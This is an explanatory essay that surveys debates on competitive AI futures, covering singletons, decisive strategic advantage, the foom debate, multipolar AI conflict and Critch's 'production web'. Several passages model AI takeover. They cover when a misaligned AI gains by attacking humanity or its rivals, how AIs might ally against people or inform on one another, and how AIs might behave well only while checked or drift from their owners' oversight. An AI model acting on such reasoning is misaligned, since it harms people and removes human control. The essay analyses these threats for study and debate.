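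Agents' values may also drift. If one per cent of eudaemonic agents in each generation came to care only about growth, and none changed back, just over a third would be left after a hundred generations. For uploads, a hundred generations might not take long. Careful checking can prevent copying errors, but an agent also changes as it learns, upgrades itself or connects to new modules. Bostrom suggested that before any major change, an upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if the result would have horrified the original.

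The third reason is that a future with eudaemonic agents is a public good. A million people may all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. They might all have preferred a fund that everyone had to pay into. This problem is the hardest of the three to solve privately, because it would remain even if the law protected all property and nobody's values ever changed.

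### The race for space

The unclaimed resources of space had already been the subject of a formal model. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, set out to replace astronomers' guesses about alien civilisations with economics. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", small craft that can build a new colony wherever they land. Stars and other useful places are oases in an empty desert, and whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found at the edge of settled space is

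*G = R / (C × A)*

where *R* is the colony's resources when it launches its seeds, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Hanson showed that *G* must settle at exactly one at the leading edge. If colonies there more than replaced themselves, some could accept slower growth in return for moving faster, and they would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The edge therefore advances at the highest speed at which colonies can just replace themselves. A colony that can afford a thousand seeds sends out a thousand, and on average 999 of them perish.

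Colonists who spend resources on anything other than staying ahead fall behind. After enough generations, those at the front care mainly about staying there, or at least behave as if they did. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This result depends on colonists starting with different values, on nobody controlling them, and on the race lasting long enough for the fastest to win.

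Hanson (2008) gave a plain-language version in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where he estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. He also worked out when it would be too late to stop the race. While the home system is growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and better equipped forces after any colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows and a variety of fast colonists has left, nobody behind them can catch up to punish or reward them.

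Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future whom Assadi credits with the first argument of this kind, replied in 2012 that keeping humane values would put an expanding civilisation at almost no disadvantage. It can copy its rivals' strategy, spreading as fast as physics allows and postponing everything enjoyable until there is nowhere left to reach. A seed already has to carry vast amounts of technical knowledge, and an instruction to build a happy society at the end would add very little to it. If the extra load slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years. Ordinary bad luck, such as a collision with dust, could easily cause a longer delay. The expansion of the universe also puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach, so the expansion of civilisations ends before such a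 small disadvantage can become significant.

Hanson had conceded part of this in 2008. A colony that left a few settlers behind would lose very little ground, and those settlers could hold a developed oasis indefinitely because attacking it takes far more resources than defending it. The regions behind the front would then be full of life, whose character would depend on which settlers had happened to stay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of them might be permanent. That would benefit humane settlers if they arrived first, but shut them out if others did.

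Shulman's reply works like the fixed budget in the earlier example, because patience protects a share that steady spending would destroy. It is convincing about the later stages of an expansion into space, but less so about what comes before. Humane agents must still have a substantial share when the race begins, and they must keep their values for billions of years while acting on almost none of them. The reply is also only about whether humane values survive, and machines could carry those values into space after competition for land and energy had ruined the humans on Earth.

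### Taxes, subsidies and the case for a singleton

Bostrom considered two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. One is to prevent their dangerous competitors from arising, which he thought hopeless as a complete solution. Some people alive now would happily copy themselves in large numbers and give up all leisure if it helped them multiply. Even if nobody like that existed, preventing such agents from appearing later might mean banning personal experiment and social change altogether.

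The other way is to change which ways of life succeed. Laws and customs already affect this, so a society could set them deliberately. It could ban outsourcing of the mind, but it would then lose all the benefits of outsourcing. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds, because agents would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. In the example of the two groups, one reinvests all its income and the other spends a tenth. Taxing the first group's income at slightly more than 5 per cent and giving the money to the second would keep their shares equal for ever.

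A country with such a tax could be outgrown by its neighbours. Its economy would grow by about 28.4 per cent a year, because half its people would still be spending money on enjoying themselves, while an equally rich neighbour in which everyone reinvested everything would grow by 30 per cent. After a century, the first country would own about 17 per cent of their combined wealth. If it abolished the tax, it could nearly match its neighbour's growth, but only because the group that never spends would come to own almost everything at home as well. Bostrom concluded that competition would reappear between countries, and that governments that foresaw this might give up their eudaemonic policies long before anyone overtook them.

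Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control the process, because it would have no external rivals. It could leave most people's lives alone and intervene only against developments that threatened its basic laws. To keep control across interstellar distances, it could delay colonisation until it knew how to build colonists who wanted to obey those laws and would pass that wish on to their descendants.

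The argument assumes that whoever grows fastest eventually decides what happens to everyone else. A small country that could defend itself indefinitely would not need to keep up. Countries might also agree to restrain themselves without a world government. Assadi's analysis includes both possibilities alongside world government.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as a regulated market, doesn't count. The historical example is agriculture, which could feed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering could. Farmers therefore tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Over thousands of years nearly everybody became a farmer,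 although humanity never decided on it.

One of three conditions that could prevent such an outcome is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad results. It might develop out of institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold help with nuclear power but cannot use force. It might also come about by conquest, which a large economic lead could make possible. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump would take the United States or China from about 15 per cent to perhaps 95. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth has left.

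Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a central power. In the 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, were at risk of overfishing, so they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. States find this harder, because they can't reveal their full strength without weakening it and can't bind their future governments. They could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But such machines could be secretly rigged. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound to experts but accepted fakes. The winning program passed an object containing very little nuclear material.

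The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because nobody could easily reach them by sea. In the distant future, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

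*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)*

Someone who put these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would get a lower bound of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. These numbers are only examples, and Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. The bound also assumes that in the meantime humanity does not go extinct and uncontrolled AI does not seize power. A 10 per cent chance of one or the other would lower it to about 19 per cent. A bound below 1 per cent would require about 80 per cent confidence in each condition in turn, or near certainty about one of them. The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to act.

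The calculation is most useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. It doesn't establish how bad the danger is, since a future nobody would have chosen could still be pleasant. The assumption of inevitability is also open to doubt. Competition might favour something most people would have accepted anyway, and Shulman's argument gives one reason to think it could at least leave humane values intact.

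### The dangers of a singleton

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might become a permanent, oppressive world regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime could last. Past dictatorships had to keep up with freer countries, which also showed the dictatorships' subjects that life could be better. A world dictatorship would have no such competition, so it could let science and the economy stagnate. Stagnation would make the regime more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule for officials to follow.

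AI could make such a regime still more durable. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might turn against them, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes rulers who replace both with loyal machines. They could store a copy of a system whose loyalty they trusted and keep replacing their workforce with fresh copies of it. AI systems need not die of old age, and if their goals began to drift, it might be possible to restore an earlier version. Storing copies would also help a good government preserve its constitution, but the capacity that would let humanity choose its future could also make a bad choice permanent.

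A well-meaning singleton could fail too. Hanson, whom Assadi cites on this point, observes that companies, legal systems and software all tend to decay with age. Competitors usually replace them, but a world government would have none. Sotala expects every effort to hold evolution back to fail, including a singleton's.

Assadi has a more general reason to be pessimistic about remedies. The danger is greatest if competition shapes history more than people's decisions do, but then a decision to stop the competition is unlikely to succeed. Multilateral coordination might be a safer aim than world government because it doesn't require anyone to hold supreme power, although members could leave whenever it benefited them. No one has yet worked out a convincing route to either. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, who helps organise meetings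 on how society might work once AI can do nearly all human jobs, says nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would still count.

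## One winner or many, and whether rivalry protects people, from 2008

A singleton could also arise without any agreement, if one AI project pulled so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Competition among many agents would then hardly begin. In late 2008 Hanson debated this possibility on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of self-improving AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.

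### The debate over self-improving AI

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own design could improve its own ability to make improvements, whereas scientists improve their theories and instruments with much the same brain as the first farmers. He compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the speed instead grew in proportion to the distance already covered, progress would become exponential. An AI would have to pass some threshold of ability before it could improve itself. After that, in Hanson's summary of the view, it might go from much stupider than people to much cleverer in less than a week, before any other project had time to react.

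Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools in the 1960s to help it build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

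Engelbart's failure is better evidence about tools than about minds. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team had not taken over the planet, as human brains had, because a computer mouse did not let Engelbart redesign his own brain. But Hanson also had a more general account of when a winner leaves everyone else behind. Competitors stay close together if they can copy each other's ideas, follow common standards and buy supplies from one another. They drift apart if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if one win makes the next easier. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information.

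By the end of the debate, Hanson thought that whether one project could overtake the world depended on how much clever design matters in AI compared with accumulated knowledge. If knowledge matters most, developers who share it will advance together, however fast the whole industry grows. If design matters most, one team might find an insight that doubles its system's effectiveness, which helps the team find the next. Twenty such insights in a row would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even that would be far too little to overtake the world, and he saw no sign in AI research that so many powerful insights lie close together.

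The language models of the next decade and a half fit his picture better in one respect, since they gained much of their ability from enormous quantities of text and several companies built similar models at around the same time. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that do their own research, so the success of models that people designed is only weak evidence against it. He also doubted that sharing would keep competitors level. A project could share its results openly for years, then stop, keep reading what the others published, and add its own secret discoveries.

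Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars* warned that people could bring about a winner-takes-all race by believing in one. Yudkowsky had imagined a state one day ahead of its rivals in running uploaded researchers. Within two hours the researchers might think a million times faster than people, and the state could share the method only if it trusted every partner not to hold back a better one. Shulman had added that any president who understood the situation would nationalise the company responsible. Hanson replied that people can describe any new technology as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group thinks it does. A project that announced its intention to take over the world, however benevolently, would invite attack even if it had no chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky objected that a cliff in the technology would exist whatever anyone believed. Both points can be true, since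 fear of a cliff can start a war whether or not the cliff exists.

### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed when the front-runner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a lead is decisive depends on its length and on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. If two projects follow the same path and one is ahead by a fixed time, then

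*leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)*

If the leader is three months ahead and capability doubles once a year, it is about 1.19 times as capable as its nearest rival, which is only a commercial advantage. If capability doubles every week, three months contain thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable.

*Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. To outcompete the rest of the world, the team would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that with a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He concluded that very fast change could give a project a decisive lead, especially if the change took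 everyone by surprise, but saw little reason to expect such a lead otherwise.

One reader objected that a project does not need to outproduce the whole economy if it can defeat the main armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought it more likely that states would confiscate the assets of a company that had become too powerful. Readers also discussed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945, which might have allowed the United States to dominate the world. But the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. A small company with an equally great invention would have had a harder time than the United States, which was already a large part of the world economy.

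The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a better precedent for a small group. In each case a few hundred men overthrew a state of millions, though they were helped by epidemics and by many local people who hated their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out in the same discussion that an AI could find local allies too. It might advise one side on strategy in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the war was over.

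In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could win even without an explosion, during a gradual or "soft" takeoff. He meant something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Three months would then bring as much progress as two and a half to twenty-five years did in the nineteenth century, and a navy twenty-five years ahead of its enemy would usually have won. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, however, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he advised against including the original post in an annual collection.

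The formula has a weakness, because a lead measured in months can shrink or grow when research speeds up. If the leader sells its best AI to everyone and all laboratories then work ten times faster, a rival three months behind will do that work in about nine days, while the leader's advantage stays at 1.19. If the leader keeps its best AI for its own researchers, only the leader speeds up, and the gap widens every day. But a company that holds back its best AI also earns less from sales, so it has less money to buy chips.

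RAND, an American research organisation, describes the same disagreement about countries. One view is that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, because rivals can imitate and invest, and that only the timing is uncertain. The other is that a leading country could use its early advantage to restrict a rival's ability to compete and make its own lead permanent.

General AI capabilities have recently improved faster, which Tillman (2026) attributes largely to models that spend more computation on a problem before they answer, chiefly by reasoning at length. By the formula above, faster progress makes a lead of any given length worth more. Spending more computation on each problem also favours whoever has the most computing power, because they can get better answers from the same model. But competitors with enough chips can use the method too, and progress is still far slower than weekly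 doubling.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, propose a different test in *The Polarity Problem* (2023). They assume that the first power-seeking AI will try to disable every potential rival, and that the second will try to defend itself. If *A* is the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* the time by which the second AI lags behind the first, then a single winner emerges when

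*A < L + D*

If an attack takes thirty days to prepare, a defence takes three and the second AI is fifteen days behind the first, the second AI is safe after eighteen days, twelve days before the attack is ready. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for a few days' uncertainty about each number, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. If the lag is sixty days and an attack takes six, with the same three-day defence, a single winner is practically certain. Someone who expects lags of months but attacks and defences that take only days might put the probability at 92 per cent or more.

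The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formula, because the model assumes that both AIs' takeoffs last equally long and the two terms cancel. Speed still matters indirectly. An AI that is already far cleverer than people when it starts planning will need less time to prepare an attack, so its rival could be destroyed even if it is only slightly behind.

The balance between attack and defence also changes as both sides put in more effort. Suppose a program has a hundred security flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one, there is only a one in a hundred chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If both search long enough to find all hundred, the attacker has nothing left to use. Repairing software before a dangerous AI exists would therefore make a world of several AIs more likely to last. The model is less informative about attacks that nobody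 has thought of and so cannot start preparing for. It also treats each attack as a complete success or a complete failure, whereas real attackers often do only some damage and then face an angry, weakened opponent.

### How a world of many could become a world of one

Several AIs might survive the first race but not stay separate for long. James Miller, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different periods. Many groups could share the gains when uploads first arrived, and one group could take over much later, when some mind learned to improve itself rapidly.

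*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this could happen without a sudden breakthrough. A superorganism here is a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy of an accountant when she is rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete it when the job is done. Its accountants would then always be at their best, which might multiply output severalfold. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep only the one that learned most, then copy that one and repeat the process. Because both practices involve deleting copies, an upload who wanted to go on living would refuse to take part.

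If competition has pushed wages down to the price of hardware, as Hanson expected, even a modest productivity advantage lets the superorganism outbid everyone else for computing power. Independent uploads who live on their wages then can't afford to run. A national ban would have the same weakness as Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, since neighbouring countries without a ban could outgrow the country that imposed it.

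Superorganisms would also be hard to deter. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. This threat is enough to restrain people who care about their own lives. It would not restrain a superorganism, because the loss would resemble the deletions it carries out every day, and it could replace the dead with new copies run on captured hardware.

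Copies could also build a singleton peacefully. Shulman proposed that countries check treaties using joint inspection teams staffed with copies from each side. To protect each country's secrets, the copies could send only short public messages and would regularly be restored to an earlier saved state, so that they forgot what they had seen. If this worked between two superorganisms, it could work among many, and an agreement that all of them could enforce would amount to a world government. He thought they would have good reason to want one, because unrestrained competition would force all of them to accept risky changes to their own minds.

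The theory depends on uploads who don't mind being deleted. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose body is destroyed would survive if an exact copy appeared elsewhere, so such uploads might not be rare. AI systems that are not uploads may not need to be persuaded to accept deletion.

### Whether several misaligned AIs are safer than one

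Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein believe people are probably safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI takes over, humanity has the same chance of a good outcome. If many coexist, about a tenth will share human values, and people may retain some influence through alliances, as small states do.

Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how many must be friendly to protect people. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent. The chance of at least two is 26 per cent, and of at least three only 7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent chance with a single AI. In a very large population, almost certainly about a tenth will be friendly, so people are nearly sure to be safe if a twentieth is enough and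 nearly sure to be in danger if a fifth is needed. But alignment may not be independent. If all the developers train their systems in similar ways, the same mistake may affect them all, and ten AIs then offer little more protection than one.

Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because its agents would waste most of their resources on arming against each other. He also wanted some authority able to stop a sadist from tormenting simulated minds in private. He was judging the whole future, which is a broader question than whether people would survive the next few decades among several misaligned AIs. Their survival would depend on whether the AIs fight, bargain or unite.

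### If they fight

Two AIs with incompatible goals threaten each other as much as they threaten people. If one's goal is to fill the world with paperclips and the other's is to fill it with pencils, each must eventually stop the other. Even an AI's next version could threaten it if the developer changes the goals slightly.

Rivals give an AI a reason to attack sooner. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1 per cent and doubles every year, while the number of equally strong competitors grows by half. Its chance of ending up as the sole winner rises by a third each year, so it waits. If that 1 per cent chance instead grows by half each year while the number of competitors doubles, its prospects fall by a quarter annually, and it does best to attack at once, even though it will probably fail. A world with many weak, desperate AIs would therefore see a series of failed attacks, each of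 which warned people about the danger. This assumes that an AI prefers a 1 per cent chance of winning everything to a quiet existence.

Rivalry also changes whom it makes sense for an AI to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI that earns one unit of value per period, discounts the future by 1 per cent a period, and faces a 1 per cent risk each period that people will shut it down. It can expect about 50 units if it cooperates and 99 if it seizes control, minus whatever it loses in the attack, so it attacks if it would lose less than about 49. If rival AIs add 4 percentage points to the shutdown risk, cooperation is worth only about 17 units. Removing people but not the rivals raises this to about 19, so attacking people alone is worthwhile only if the AI would lose very little. Removing both people and rivals is worthwhile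 if it would lose less than about 82. In this version of the model, rivals therefore make an attack on people alone less attractive and an attack on everyone more attractive.

People could benefit if powerful AIs fought each other. Whenever one came close to winning, the others would have strong reason to help people stop it, and they could expose plots that human investigators would miss. Some Native American nations similarly preserved their independence in the eighteenth century by playing Britain and France off against each other, but their position became much weaker once Britain had won.

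People might also die in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, and they consider many AIs safer than one only if such conflicts are rare. AIs would have some reason to spare power stations and chip factories, which they would want to capture intact, but no such reason to spare farms, hospitals or clean air. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which is otherwise sympathetic to a world of many AIs, lists continual takeover attempts among the dangers of such a world. It adds that human governments with nuclear weapons might strike first if they thought a rival was about to gain control of everything. Fighting between AIs gives people time to make themselves secure, but they are still in danger if one AI wins before they have done so.

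### If they bargain

War destroys some of the resources the winner hopes to gain. If two equally strong AIs fight over resources worth 100 and the war destroys a fifth, each can expect 40 on average. Both do better by splitting the resources evenly and taking 50 each. Hanson makes the same observation about people, whose values conflict mainly over how to use resources that fighting would consume.

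AIs might find such agreements easier to make than people do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's source code. A program that can check in advance how another will respond may cooperate where strangers would not. But reading the code of a very large learned system may reveal little about what it will do. Agreements may also fail if two AIs grow at different speeds. The slower one may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, because it knows that it will later be weaker and that the faster one may then demand a new division.

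A bargain among AIs is good for people if at least one of the parties wants them to have something. The argument for having many AIs rather than one is strongest in this case. A friendly AI with a tenth of the resources of a very rich world could keep everyone fed and housed from its own share, without persuading the other AIs to care. Under a single misaligned ruler, people would have no AI on their side. If none of the parties cares about people, peace among them protects people from stray missiles but also means the AIs don't need human allies.

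### If they unite against people

In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that AIs would ally against people. Even if no AI got far ahead of the others, he argued, all of them together could get far ahead of people. If they had no innate regard for human beings, they would find it "a trivial coordination problem" to exclude slow, defenceless people who contributed nothing from the system, and every AI would gain by it.

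Hanson replied that this is far from trivial. AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and an AI that saw others take everything from one group might fear being next. However, institutions have often protected only some people. Colonial courts, for example, enforced contracts between settlers while the settlers took land from its earlier inhabitants. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* accepts Hanson's premise of gradual, shared growth but questions how long property rights would hold, given that farmers displaced nomads by force. A few large families of AI copies might not need general laws. They could instead make treaties with each other, as states do, which would protect only the signatories.

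Distrust among the AIs is a better reason to doubt an alliance. Each member knows that the others mean to get rid of it once people are gone, so each would like to strike first, and the slowest-growing member has the most to fear from waiting. An AI whose goal requires living humans, even as captives, would have to oppose any plan to kill them. But an unstable alliance can still be lethal. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but stayed allied until Germany surrendered.

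A conspiracy is also vulnerable to informers. Any member could reveal the plan to people, earning their trust and ruining its competitors. People could encourage this by promising a misaligned AI computing power, or whatever else it wanted, in return for a confession. An AI with a poor chance of winning the coming struggle might well accept. But it would have to believe that frightened people would keep their promise to a machine that had just admitted to plotting against them, and it could not sue them if they broke it.

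## Automated companies and institutions that stop needing people, from 2014

The AIs in these conflicts all have goals that would require people to give something up. Another line of argument, which began in 2014, holds that competition among companies and governments could lead to a world that runs without people, even if every machine did roughly what its owner asked.

### Moloch and the ascended economy

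In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going when everybody hates it. His answer was Moloch, an ancient god who stands for everything cruel about modern civilisation in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The name is ironic, since his point is that nobody is in charge.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. If nobody treats the waste, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they earn nothing again.

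Alexander called this a multipolar trap. Competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others copy them or fail. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they gave up is gone. He found the same pattern in arms races, overpopulation and sweatshops. A trap can persist even if it benefits no one. One example is an imaginary country where the law requires citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or refuses to help enforce the law. Everyone would like to abolish the law, but the others would kill whoever objected first.

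Real societies are not this bad, and Alexander listed several reasons. People often have resources to spare. Workers need food and sleep, which limits how hard an employer can drive them. Companies have to please customers, politicians have to please voters, and people sometimes agree on rules and enforce them. He worried that technology would weaken these restraints, for example by supplying workers who never sleep. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to tend the world for the sake of human values, which resembles a benevolent version of Bostrom's singleton.

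Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that the essay seems to assume completely selfish people, and argues that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. That much kindness is not enough in the lake example. A farmer who counts each dollar the others lose as five cents of his own still switches his filter off, because he gains $299 and counts their losses as only about $50. Goodwill would help more if the farmers used it to agree on a rule and enforce it, as the fishermen of Alanya did.

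Alexander applied the idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, each time for good commercial reasons. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries end up in lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is as profitable as before, but it no longer benefits any person.

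Two automated companies might keep each other in business. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding without any human customers.

Alexander doubted that this would happen often. People founded the first companies to sell things to people, and later companies sold things to those companies, so every chain of trade ought to end with a human customer, and every chain of ownership with a human shareholder. Nobody would pay to set up a closed loop, so one could form only by accident. Automated trade has gone wrong by accident before, when two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Long chains may also distort what the people at the end of them want. If each company passes on 99 per cent of what its customer wanted, only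 about 37 per cent is left after a hundred companies.

Alexander did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. His reassurance about customers is also incomplete, because customers direct an economy only while they have money, and most people get their money from wages.

### The production web

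The AI researcher Andrew Critch turned the ascended economy into a detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with language understanding, and software companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants study a company's cash flow, working methods and messages, and recommend more profitable decisions. Soon managers let the software direct their staff and even settle quarrels. Companies that hold back start losing to competitors that rely on the software.

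Companies that are almost fully automated can negotiate much faster than people, so they increasingly trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, property companies, builders and electricity companies join with factories whose robots can make nearly anything. Together they can provide everything each of them needs. Critch calls the result a production web. One company in the web then develops an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the assistant for managers. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

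At first people do extremely well, with cheap and plentiful goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is going on. Nobody can win a lawsuit against the companies, because a case under American competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and they are better off than ever. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the web of companies is serving people or only keeping them quiet.

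Eventually everyone agrees that something is wrong, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for necessities. The companies no longer need to please anybody. They gradually use up or ruin things machines don't need, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments insist on regular reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. By the time people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

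The fastest version takes little more than a year. It begins with automated organisations that have no staff and earn a digital currency by arranging deals. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, publish favourable news about themselves, and give away houses and food. Finally, three of them divide up the Earth to avoid a war, then cover it with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day, so one would become about 60 million in ten days if materials held out.

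These versions all involve what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, a pattern that continues whichever agent carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Someone who wanted to keep one member away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that person to leave the group.

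Competition keeps the production web on course, because if one company slows down to protect people, a faster one takes its customers. Critch therefore thinks that preventing this probably requires both agents that strongly prefer not to marginalise people and rules that reduce the pressure to produce. Some processes of this kind are useful, such as a market in which private firms compete to provide better safety regulation. Others are dangerous even when no trade is involved. If two countries both promise to answer any attack with total destruction, a false alarm can kill everyone, whether a machine or an obedient officer responds to it.

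The beginning of the story is more convincing than the end. Managers already have strong reasons to buy software that makes their companies more profitable. Using up the oxygen in the atmosphere would be an immense undertaking, and the story names no product that would require it. Ruining farmland or taking it over would be much easier.

### Would aligned companies abandon their owners?

In the comments on the post, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the story was about ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants end up with goals that their owners don't share. Research on aligning one AI with one user already aims to prevent that. She accepted that several aligned AIs with different users might reach a bad result together, as the fish farmers do. But she found it plausible that alignment would solve this problem too, because people could ask their aligned AIs to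 design better ways of cooperating.

Christiano further argued that a company that faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. The only difference would be that it used the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He asked when and why such a company would stop doing what they wished. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned AI ought to work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity. And if all the companies were heading for a disaster that none of their owners wanted, an aligned chief executive could explain this to the board.

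Critch replied that the board would no longer be holding such meetings. At first, the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the directors, who correct its course. But meetings take time, and a company whose directors need a day to approve a deal will lose business to a rival that can close one in an hour. The directors therefore tell the AI to act without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Each board wishes the others would stop, but a board that stopped alone would lose business, and competition law makes it harder for them to agree to stop together.

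Christiano still considered this misalignment. Standard examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want, and an AI that behaves well only while someone is checking.

Part of the dispute was about the word. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. He compared 1 multiplied by itself a million times, which is still 1, with

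*0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10^(−44)*

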